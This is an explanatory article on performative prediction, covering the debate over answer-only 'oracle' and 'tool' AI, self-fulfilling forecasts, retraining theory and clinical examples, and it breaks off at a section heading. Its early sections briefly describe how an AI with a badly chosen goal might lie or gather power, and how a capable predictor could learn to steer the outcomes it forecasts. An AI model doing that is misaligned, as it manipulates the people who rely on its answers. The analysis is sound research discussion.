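# Predictions that change what they predict, and the safety of answer-only AI

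## Oracles, tools and predictions that affect their subject

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place. The proposal is appealing because a system that cannot spend money, send messages or run machinery seems to have no means of doing harm, however capable it becomes.

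However, people act on answers, and some questions are about what people will do. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and a forecast that a road will be clear can fill it with cars. In such cases the answer affects the outcome it predicts, so "it only answers questions" is an incomplete description of what the system does.

### Oracle, tool and agent

Oracles are usually contrasted with agents, which choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

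In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a more hopeful version in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used Google Maps as the model. The program considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask again, or ignore it. Karnofsky used the word "tool" for systems like this, which compute and display options or plans and leave a person to carry them out.

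Tools and agents differ in one line of the program. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a reader, including the action, its probable results and other actions that scored well. Programmers can write the second step either way if they can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky held that this separation is possible in nearly all modern software. He was less sure about intelligence in general, but was inclined to believe it is possible there too.

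Karnofsky also wanted to distinguish tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about were either confined agents with goals of their own or agents carefully built to have the goal of being helpful, whereas a tool has no goal. The distinction matters less if "oracle" means any system that can only answer, whether or not anything inside it resembles a goal. A tool AI that only displays its results is then an oracle too, and whether it has a goal is a separate question about how its builders made it.

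The strongest argument for the safety of answer-only AI is that it removes what makes an agent dangerous. An agent with a badly chosen goal may serve that goal better by lying to people or gathering power than by doing what its owners had in mind. A system that cannot act has no means of pursuing such a goal, and a tool has no goal to pursue. A tool scores options by arithmetic on fixed data and then reports the results, and neither step instructs it to bring anything about. It will make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking a poor option first, but it has no reason to trick anyone, so these are ordinary mistakes that a reader can catch and discard. If it needs more data, it can recommend collecting them, give its reasons, and wait. Karnofsky added that people could use a tool to examine and test a goal before giving that goal to an agent.

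This argument has considerable merit, and much of the early criticism didn't address it. That criticism held that people would turn tools into agents anyway, which is a claim about people and markets. Stuart Armstrong replied more directly in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that a tool's plans still affect the world through the people who read them, so nearly everything depends on how the tool writes its summaries.

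A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out a related ambiguity. When a program predicts "what would happen under action A", it might be predicting what happens if people carry out A, or what happens if the program prints A. Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, a route planner, is also a standard example of a prediction that alters its own subject. The two readings hardly differ when one driver plans one trip, but they differ a great deal when millions of drivers consult the program, because printing the routes is enough to change traffic.

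### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Machine learning researchers have used the term since 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys their work on the subject. Performative predictions take two main forms.

A prediction is self-fulfilling when it makes its own outcome more likely. The classic example is a parable about a bank run in the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank is solvent and flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour of insolvency spreads. Anxious depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the withdrawals ruin the bank.

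A self-defeating prediction makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose a traffic service reports that the bypass is quiet and recommends it. Drivers who would have stayed on the main road switch to the bypass, and it fills up. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

The two cases differ in how people respond to what they expect others to do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because it is wise to withdraw if others are withdrawing. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. The same people can be both on the same morning, so we can't tell from the prediction alone whether it will fulfil or defeat itself, because that depends on the situation.

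Merton's definition was narrower than the one above. He required the belief to be false at the outset and to become true because people acted on it. The wider definition also covers a poll that raises a candidate's chance of winning from 55 to 60 per cent, even though no false belief became true. It is harder to apply, because saying that a prediction changed a probability means comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had heard the prediction. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects that nobody can ever observe what would have happened. He prefers to compare a theory's record before and after people come to believe it. His objection is hard to answer for a single forecast of a single election. It has less force for a model that issues thousands of predictions, since researchers can withhold some of them, or find a comparable group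 that never received any, and estimate the average difference.

A prediction can change what it predicts even when its subject is not human, as long as someone who hears the prediction can act on the subject. Merton thought that this effect was peculiar to human affairs, and pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. He was right about the comet, but in Harel's counterexample a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will strike the Earth in a hundred days, and an engineer who believes the forecast invents a way to stop it.

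### The early debate: can a public prediction be correct?

Economists were the first to study the problem. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome, and that accurate economic forecasting was therefore impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train, where each man's best choice of station depends on what he thinks the other will predict, and so on without end. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In 1954 two papers answered Morgenstern by proving that a forecaster can, in principle, announce a prediction, let people react to it, and still be right. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg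 and Modigliani, dealt with prices. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, the philosopher Karl Popper took up the same theme in 1957 and called it the "Oedipus effect".

In their short proof, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one. If *p* is the public prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R*(*p*) is the outcome after people react to it, the forecaster needs a value at which *R*(*p*) = *p*. This value is called a fixed point, and it is a prediction that is still correct after it is announced.

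In the bypass example, let *p* be the share of the road's capacity that the service predicts drivers will use. Drivers use 90 per cent if the service announces an empty road and 30 per cent if it announces a full one. Suppose that between these extremes the share they actually use follows a straight line, *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*. A prediction of 50 per cent is then wrong, because drivers respond by using 60 per cent, but a prediction of 56.25 per cent comes true exactly.

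The straight line is only for convenience, and any continuous response, meaning one without jumps, will do. The outcome cannot be below the prediction at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1, because outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The response curve therefore starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. For several variables at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the three economists used.

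The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more than one. If no depositor withdraws when the forecast is for calm, and every depositor withdraws when the forecast is for a run, both forecasts are correct. The depositors would have a strong preference between the two, but accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Critics have mostly challenged the assumptions rather than the logic. Harel collects several of their cases. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so the response cannot be continuous. This seems a minor problem for a national election, where each step is tiny and a forecaster can come very close. Thresholds are more serious, because they make many people change their behaviour at once. Shops price goods at $39.99 because they believe many buyers will refuse to pay $40, and if they are right, demand drops abruptly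 at $40. If an event has an 80 per cent chance whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, no single forecast is correct. Harel also argues that inventive reactions like the engineer's are unpredictable in principle, so in such cases a forecaster has no response curve to work with.

Even where a correct public prediction exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that finding it requires knowing the whole response to the forecast, including how far people will believe it, and that a forecaster may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in otherwise well-behaved model economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result is best taken as refuting the claim that public prediction must fail, but it does not guarantee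 that any given forecaster will succeed.

Recent work replaces the single correct number with calibration, a standard that forecasters can meet over many cases. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a probability of 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be calibrated while giving little information, for instance by announcing the long-run average chance of rain every day.

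Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find predictions that pass a chosen set of calibration tests, to within a small error, however abruptly people respond to the predictions. In the threshold example, a forecaster could choose at random between 49 and 50 per cent. The event would then happen about half the time, so anyone who pooled the two forecasts would see no problem, even though each forecast on its own is wrong by about thirty percentage points.

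Perdomo's other result is less comforting, because it shows that a prediction can pass every such test and explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose that announcing a 50 per cent chance of an event leaves it with that chance, while announcing 100 per cent makes it certain. Both announcements are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is informative, and only because it causes the event. Merton had noticed something similar about prophets, who cite the course of events as proof that they were right from the start. A good record is not enough to tell whether a forecaster foresaw the outcomes or helped to produce them.

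### Three routes from an answer to the world

The early debate was almost entirely about people changing their plans because they believed a forecast. An answer can take effect in two other ways, which work differently.

An answer can guide a decision about the person it describes. Perdomo's example is a model that predicts heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history. A doctor sees a high risk and prescribes treatment, which lowers the risk. The patient doesn't have to believe the prediction or even know about it. Performativity is usually the purpose here, since people predict heart disease mainly to prevent it. But it makes the model hard to evaluate, because a patient marked as high-risk who stays well may be a false alarm or a treatment success.

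An answer can also set someone's payment. Under the US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, cuts its payments to hospitals on the basis of a statistical model of how many patients return soon after discharge. Managers who think the model is nonsense still have reason to respond, because it affects their hospital's income. A change in behaviour that occurs because someone is paid, fined or ranked according to a prediction is an incentive effect. It falls outside Harel's account, which requires people to believe the prediction they react to. It is closer to the tendency of people to behave differently once they know they are being measured, which he mentions but sets aside. Incentives also allow responses that belief alone does not. A depositor who fears for a bank can only withdraw or stay, while an organisation that loses money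 because of a number can either improve what the number measures or find a way to change the number without that improvement.

All of these routes raise two questions that arguments about oracles often confuse. One is whether the system itself gains a reason to steer, meaning that its training or scoring favours some answers because of their effect on the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that once predictions affect the data, there are two ways to predict well: learn how the world is, or push it towards a state that is easier to predict. A system can end up pushing without having any wishes, provided that a selection process rewards accuracy and pushing improves it. The other question is how people respond to the answers, which arises even for a formula that has no reason to steer. For example, the model behind the hospital penalties is just a regression, but the hospitals have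 a stake in how many patients come back.

Where Karnofsky's argument succeeds, it shows that a tool will not set out to mislead its users. It does not establish how those users, or the people they are predicting, will act once an answer affects their savings, treatment or budget. The evidence from hospitals can show how people behave when a prediction costs them money, but not whether a far more capable predictor, trained on its own record of success, would learn to influence the outcomes it predicts.

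## The mathematics of predicting a world that reacts

The distinction between learning how the world is and pushing it somewhere more predictable comes from the framework in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020). The paper takes the standard mathematics of machine learning and lets the choice of model change the data. This one change gives "the best model" two different meanings. Under one of them, a model can be accurate partly because of its influence on the data.

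### The distribution map

In ordinary supervised learning, a developer has a set of examples, each with features *x* (such as a loan applicant's income and debts) and an outcome *y* (whether the applicant defaulted). A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one example. A common one is squared loss, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. The developer trains the model by looking for the parameters with the lowest expected loss, or risk. The theory assumes the examples come from one fixed distribution, so the pattern of who applies and who defaults stays the same whichever model the developer picks.

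Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, *D*. For each model θ, *D*(θ) is the data the world would produce if someone deployed that model. The map doesn't specify how the model changes the data. A bank's applicants might default more often because a bad score brought them a higher interest rate, or they might rearrange their finances to look safer. Developers usually don't know the map, so they have to deploy a model to see what data result.

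The basic map also has no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that the environment in this map reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is a strong simplification, since applicants who have learned to game one model will bring that knowledge to the next.

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the expected loss of model θ on the data that arise when model φ is deployed. The performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), its expected loss on the data that arise from its own deployment. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that arise from its deployment. Of the two, only optimality accounts for how deploying a different model would change the data.

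Stability matters because developers respond to an outdated model by collecting new data, fitting a new model and deploying it, then repeating the process. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call the idealised version of this routine repeated risk minimisation, and stable models are exactly the ones it leaves unchanged. They are fixed points like those in the 1954 papers, except that each is a whole model rather than a single number.

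A developer can check stability by deploying one model, refitting on the resulting data and seeing whether another model does better on that data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that checking optimality is much harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would have performed on the data its own deployment would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model even though a better one may exist.

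### A coin that follows the forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature *X*, which is either +1 or −1, and announces ½ + θ*X* as the probability of heads. The true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the feedback, so a forecast further from ½ shifts the true probability further in the same direction.

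Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.1, and consider only the tosses with *X* = +1, since the others mirror them. If the forecaster starts at θ = 0 and announces 50 per cent, heads come up 70 per cent of the time. Refitting to those tosses gives θ = 0.2. The forecaster then announces 70 per cent, and heads come up 72 per cent of the time, so the next fit is 0.22. The following fit is 0.222, and the sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.2222. At that value, the forecast and the frequency of heads are both about 72.22 per cent, and retraining changes nothing.

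The optimal model is instead at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. It forecasts 75 per cent when the true rate is 72.5 per cent, yet its expected squared error is lower than that of the stable model, whose forecasts match the true rate exactly.

If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the randomness of the toss and remains even if the forecaster knows *q*. It is largest when *q* is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain. The second term is the penalty for a forecast that differs from *q*.

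| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.2222 | 0.25 |
| Announced chance of heads | 72.22% | 75% |
| True chance of heads | 72.22% | 72.5% |
| Error from the randomness of the toss | 0.2006 | 0.1994 |
| Error from missing the true chance | 0 | 0.0006 |
| Total expected squared error | 0.2006 | 0.2000 |

The optimal model lowers its expected penalty by making outcomes more extreme. Starting from the stable forecast, a slight exaggeration adds almost no penalty for inaccuracy, because that penalty is the square of a tiny miss. The same exaggeration moves the coin away from even odds, which reduces the randomness roughly in proportion to the size of the exaggeration. Some exaggeration therefore always lowers the expected penalty in this example, and the optimal amount grows with the strength of the feedback. With ε at 0.25, the optimal model predicts 90 per cent for an event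 that happens 80 per cent of the time.

If the coin moves against the forecast instead, the distortion reverses. With ε at −0.1, the optimal forecast is about 66.7 per cent when the true rate is 68.3 per cent, because a more confident forecast would pull the coin closer to even odds. In both cases, the forecaster shifts the forecast in the direction that makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Learning and steering

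Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two sources of accuracy with a simple identity. Suppose φ is the model in use today and θ is a possible replacement. Then:

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term on the right is the replacement's loss on the world as it stands, and reducing it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss from moving the world to a new distribution, and reducing that is steering.

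The coin example shows the trade-off between learning and steering. On the tosses that the stable model φ produces, the optimal model θ would have an error of 0.2014, compared with 0.2006 for φ. But deploying θ shifts the coin, which lowers θ's error by 0.0014 to 0.2000. The optimal model therefore loses 0.0008 in learning but gains 0.0014 by steering.

This affects whether a system is rewarded for steering. Retraining compares candidate models on data that already exist, so only the learning term enters the comparison. The selected model will still change the data once it is deployed, but it was not selected for doing so. Suppose instead that a company tries several models in separate cities for a year and keeps the one with the smallest errors. That comparison includes the steering term, so it can favour a model that exaggerates, even if nobody at the company knows about performative prediction.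 A scoring rule applied to a single forecast can also reward steering.

### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, retraining converged quickly because the feedback was weak. More generally, the main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if ε is smaller than γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

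The other constants describe the loss function. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as the parameters vary, can change. Moving either the parameters or a data point by a distance *d* changes it by at most β*d*. The strong convexity constant γ sets a minimum curvature. As a function of the parameters, the loss bends upwards at least as sharply as the parabola ½γθ².

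The proof compares two developers who start from different models, a distance *d* apart, and each retrain once:

1. Their models produce data sets that are at most ε*d* apart.
2. The second developer's new model sits at the bottom of the loss curve for the second data set, where the gradient is zero.
3. On the first data set, the gradient at that same model can differ from zero by at most β times ε*d*.
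4. Because the curve bends upwards at a rate of at least γ, a point with so small a gradient lies within εβ*d*/γ of the bottom. The bottom of this curve is the first developer's new model.

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the developers' models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, every round brings the models closer, and all starting points lead to the same stable model. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε, and the distance to 0.2222 shrinks tenfold with each round.

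The conditions are strict, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of them is missing. In their simplest counterexample, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 if θ is ½ or more and always 1 if θ is less than ½. A developer who deploys 0 sees the outcome 1, refits, and deploys 1. The outcome is then 0, so the next model is 0 again. Retraining alternates between the two forever, and every model it deploys is as wrong as possible. No stable model exists here, but the optimal model is θ = ½, which has an error of ¼ every time.

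The problem in that example is the jump at ½, which makes the sensitivity infinite. Such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers act on thresholds, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, it creates a jump at that cut-off.

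Weak feedback does not guarantee that retraining will settle if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example where the loss is linear in θ and θ is confined between −1 and 1. Retraining jumps from one end of this range to the other, however small ε is. A stable model exists at 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

### How far the stable model is from the best one

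Retraining leads to a stable model rather than an optimal one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two are never more than 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes as a data point moves.

The argument again weighs learning against steering. Call the distance between the two models *d*. The stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, and the curvature of the loss means that the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least ½γ*d*². Switching to the optimal model moves the data by at most ε*d*, so steering can reduce its loss by at most *L*ε*d*. When each model is measured on the data it produces, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. The reduction must therefore be at least as large as the increase, so *d* is at most 2*L*ε/γ. For the coin with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and the actual distance is about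 0.028.

This is reassuring when ε is small, but the convergence condition also allows larger values. Suppose that the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0), that the feedback is strong (ε = 0.8), and that θ can be anything from −½ to ½. Retraining still converges to θ = 0, because 0.8 is less than 1. The forecaster then announces a 50 per cent chance of heads for every toss, heads come up half the time, and the expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any model in the range. At θ = ½, the forecaster announces that heads are certain whenever *X* = +1, heads come up on 90 per cent of those tosses, and the expected squared error is only 0.10.

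As in this example, performative risk can be concave, with a curve that bends downwards like a hill, even when the loss function bends upwards and retraining converges. A developer can retrain until the model settles, confirm that no other model fits the data better, and still end up with the model that has the highest performative risk.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo's randomising forecaster can always pass tests for multicalibration, a demanding form of calibration. Multicalibration requires forecasts to match frequencies within many groups of people as well as overall, so a forecaster can't pass by offsetting errors about smokers with opposite errors about non-smokers.

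The method requires no knowledge of how people react. One such algorithm takes cases one at a time and tallies its past errors, giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts that resemble the present one. If low forecasts have been too low and high ones too high, it searches between them for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel. No outcome can then add to an existing imbalance. After *n* cases it stops learning, and for each new person it picks one of the *n* earlier forecasting rules at random. The remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many cases halve it. This is the best possible rate even when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

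For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo then proved that predictions which pass a suitable set of these tests are also performatively stable, so they share the weakness of stable models. In his example, an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most ½, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes equally between ½ and a value slightly above ½ will pass every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast, to within any chosen margin. Yet the expected squared error is about ¼, essentially the worst possible for any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 would have cut the error to 0.01.

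Perdomo concludes from this that a good predictor should use its power to steer. But accuracy does not determine which way it should steer. Announcing 0 makes the event rare, announcing 1 makes it almost certain, and the two score equally well, as with the two correct forecasts of a bank run. He raises the possibility of including the desired outcome in the loss function, so that a model of heart disease, for instance, would score well when fewer patients fell ill. The developers would then be openly choosing to build a model that steers, and would have to defend the direction they chose.

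### When people change their features

Perdomo's calibration result applies to predictions that affect outcomes but not people's features. In strategic classification, the opposite case, people change their features to get a more favorable prediction, but the true outcome doesn't change.

In the version that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyse, a bank announces a model of credit risk. Each applicant starts with features *x* and an outcome *y*, whether they would default. The applicant then picks the new features *x*′ that give the best result after subtracting the cost of changing, and the bank sees *x*′ with the original *y*. An applicant who closes two credit lines to get a better score looks safer but is as likely to default as before. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family learns that a model of school success counts the books in the home, so they buy some books.

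This is a game in which the bank moves first and the applicants respond. The performatively optimal model is the bank's best move given how applicants will respond, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. A stable model is closer to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds as well as it can to the other's current behavior.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation built from credit records of 18,357 people. They let the simulated applicants adjust three of the ten features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans. Under the incentives they chose, each applicant's best response is to shift these features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and did not converge for large ones. Because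 the applicants' reactions were simulated from real starting data, the experiment checks the theory but provides little evidence about how actual borrowers behave.

The assumption that *y* never changes is also a convenience. Someone who pays off a debt to improve a score may become less likely to default. The distribution map can represent any mixture of real and cosmetic changes, and the theorems about retraining apply to both because they depend only on how far the data move. A model can therefore be stable whether people have become less likely to default or have only learned to look that way.

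Banks face both kinds of effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could deal with the effect of interest rates on default by including the rate as an input to the model. They consider strategic changes harder to fix, because these undermine the correlations the model learned from past applicants.

### What the 2026 papers relax

The 2020 theorem needs weak, smooth feedback and a strongly curved loss. Most later work kept some version of these conditions, and it was unclear whether they reflected a limit of the retraining method or of the problem itself. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that the limit is in the problem, at least when the goal is a single stable model.

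Anagnostides and colleagues studied the factor εβ/γ from the convergence proof, which they call ρ. Retraining converges when ρ is below 1, but when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which no efficient method is known. This holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. They also proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a method that gets information about the world only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. A particular bank's problem may be much easier than these worst cases, but the results rule out a general-purpose retraining method that handles strong feedback.

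Farina and Perdomo avoided the difficulty by changing the definition of a solution. They let the developer deploy a mixture of models, with one chosen at random to make each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They proved that a large family of ordinary learning algorithms reaches this kind of stability however strongly people react, even if a small change in the model makes their reactions change suddenly.

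The algorithms in question have "no regret". An algorithm's regret is its total loss over a series of rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. It has no regret if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose the developer records every model such an algorithm deployed over *T* rounds and then picks one at random. Farina and Perdomo show that this mixture is stable to within the regret divided by *T*. This follows almost directly from the definition, because low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that arrived, and the deployed models produced those data.

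In the example where retraining failed, retraining on the latest outcome alone gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the developer instead refits to *all* the outcomes so far, the models run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and settle near ½. About half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better. Still, the models predict about ½ each time even though each outcome was certain, so a stable mixture can be as uninformative as Perdomo's calibrated forecaster.

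Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee to populations that react to several predictors at once. They also drop the assumption that the data depend only on the current model, so the guarantee holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models.

A practical obstacle was the number of models a developer would have to release. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of deployments to roughly *d* log(1/δ), where *d* is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerated departure from stability. For a general convex loss, tightening δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 could multiply the deployments by 10,000 under the earlier guarantee, but roughly doubles them under the new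 one.

At each step of the method, the developer deploys a model and uses the resulting data to find which direction in parameter space would have reduced the loss. The developer then discards the part of the space lying the other way and picks the next model from what remains. Once the remaining region is small enough, the developer calculates a probability for each model already tried, which requires no further deployments. Farina and Perdomo proved that for high accuracy no method can use substantially fewer deployments. They also showed that when ρ is 1 or less, the developer can average the parameters of the resulting mixture to get a single stable model, so randomness is needed only when the feedback is stronger than that.

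The guarantee still requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo describe a non-convex loss for which every mixture is unstable by at least ¼. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not cover the systems that prompted the debate about oracles. Even if it did, a bound proportional to the number of parameters would be of little use for a model with billions of them.

Progress on optimal models has been slower. Every known method for finding them makes substantial assumptions about the distribution map, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that even a locally optimal model can be hard to find in strategic classification. This difficulty offers little reassurance, because a selection process that compares deployed models can favour one that steers outcomes slightly, even if it never finds the optimal model.

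All these results concern the population that reacts, but developers often test a model on a small group first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a test can establish when the group, the wider population or both respond to the predictions. It still assumes smooth feedback, but not that the developer sees the whole population.

In the worst case, the two groups react in opposite ways. For example, a navigation company might test a model in San Francisco, where drivers trust it and behave as it predicts, then release it across the Bay Area, where drivers do the reverse. The model would look excellent in the trial because drivers react to its predictions, and it would fail after release for the same reason. Rodemann and colleagues derived upper limits on the resulting error, which rise as the share of people who react in the trial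 grows. More data won't help unless that share shrinks towards zero. A job centre that uses predictions to help more of its clients therefore learns less from those clients about future ones.

They illustrated the size of the effect with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3 per cent, had at least one changed feature in their records after 14 days. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model's predictions because no records of real predictions were available. Under this assumption, with 95 per cent confidence, the model's logarithmic loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the retraining data by at most 0.3. For comparison, guessing 50 per cent every time gives a loss of 0.69. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the reactions of the 3 per cent account for the rest.

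The bound is a worst case, so the true gap may be far smaller. Rodemann and colleagues nevertheless use it to give advice that conflicts with the habit of constant retraining. When developers know nothing about how people respond, the first model, fitted before anybody had reacted, has the tightest guarantee. The later rounds are still worth observing because they show how many people react, which developers can use to judge how far the first model will move the population when they release it.

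## Accurate predictions in clinics, schools and online search

The German employment records contained no real predictions, so they could not show how people respond to them. Doctors, school counsellors and web users receive predictions every day when deciding whom to treat, whom to help or which link to click, and usually no payment depends on the prediction. The prediction's effect can be large or close to nothing, and the model's accuracy is a poor indicator of how large it will be.

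### Patients who confirm a poor prognosis

Doctors sometimes reserve a treatment for the patients most likely to do well, because it is scarce or has severe side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre uses past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

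Some invented numbers illustrate what happens to the model's record. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours each year, and used to give them all radiotherapy. Sixty of the patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Forty of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months with treatment, and 20 without it. The model learns from the old records and correctly predicts survival rates of 60 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second. The centre then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

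| | Everyone treated | Only predicted survivors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a medical model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When the model sorts patients into only two groups, high and low, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors it rated high (60 of 80 under the new policy) and the share of patients who died that it rated low (80 of 120).

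Twenty more patients die each year, yet the model scores better on both measures. The squared error falls for the same reason as in the coin example. The model now misses the survival rate of the fast-growing group by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to its error on those patients. But their deaths have become easier to predict, which removes 0.08, though nobody selected the model for this effect.

With the same numbers, if the centre had at first treated nobody and then used a model to find and treat the patients with the worst prospects, it would have saved 20 lives, and the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen would cause avoidable deaths.

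Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version for a model that has one yes-or-no feature and is introduced where doctors had treated everybody or nobody. If the treatment harms neither group and doctors give it only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. This is true whether the new policy takes an effective treatment away from one group or brings it to the other, and whether the model ranked past patients well or badly. In simulations with treatments that help on average, they found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They used no patient records, so how often this happens in real hospitals is unknown.

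### Calibration before and after deployment

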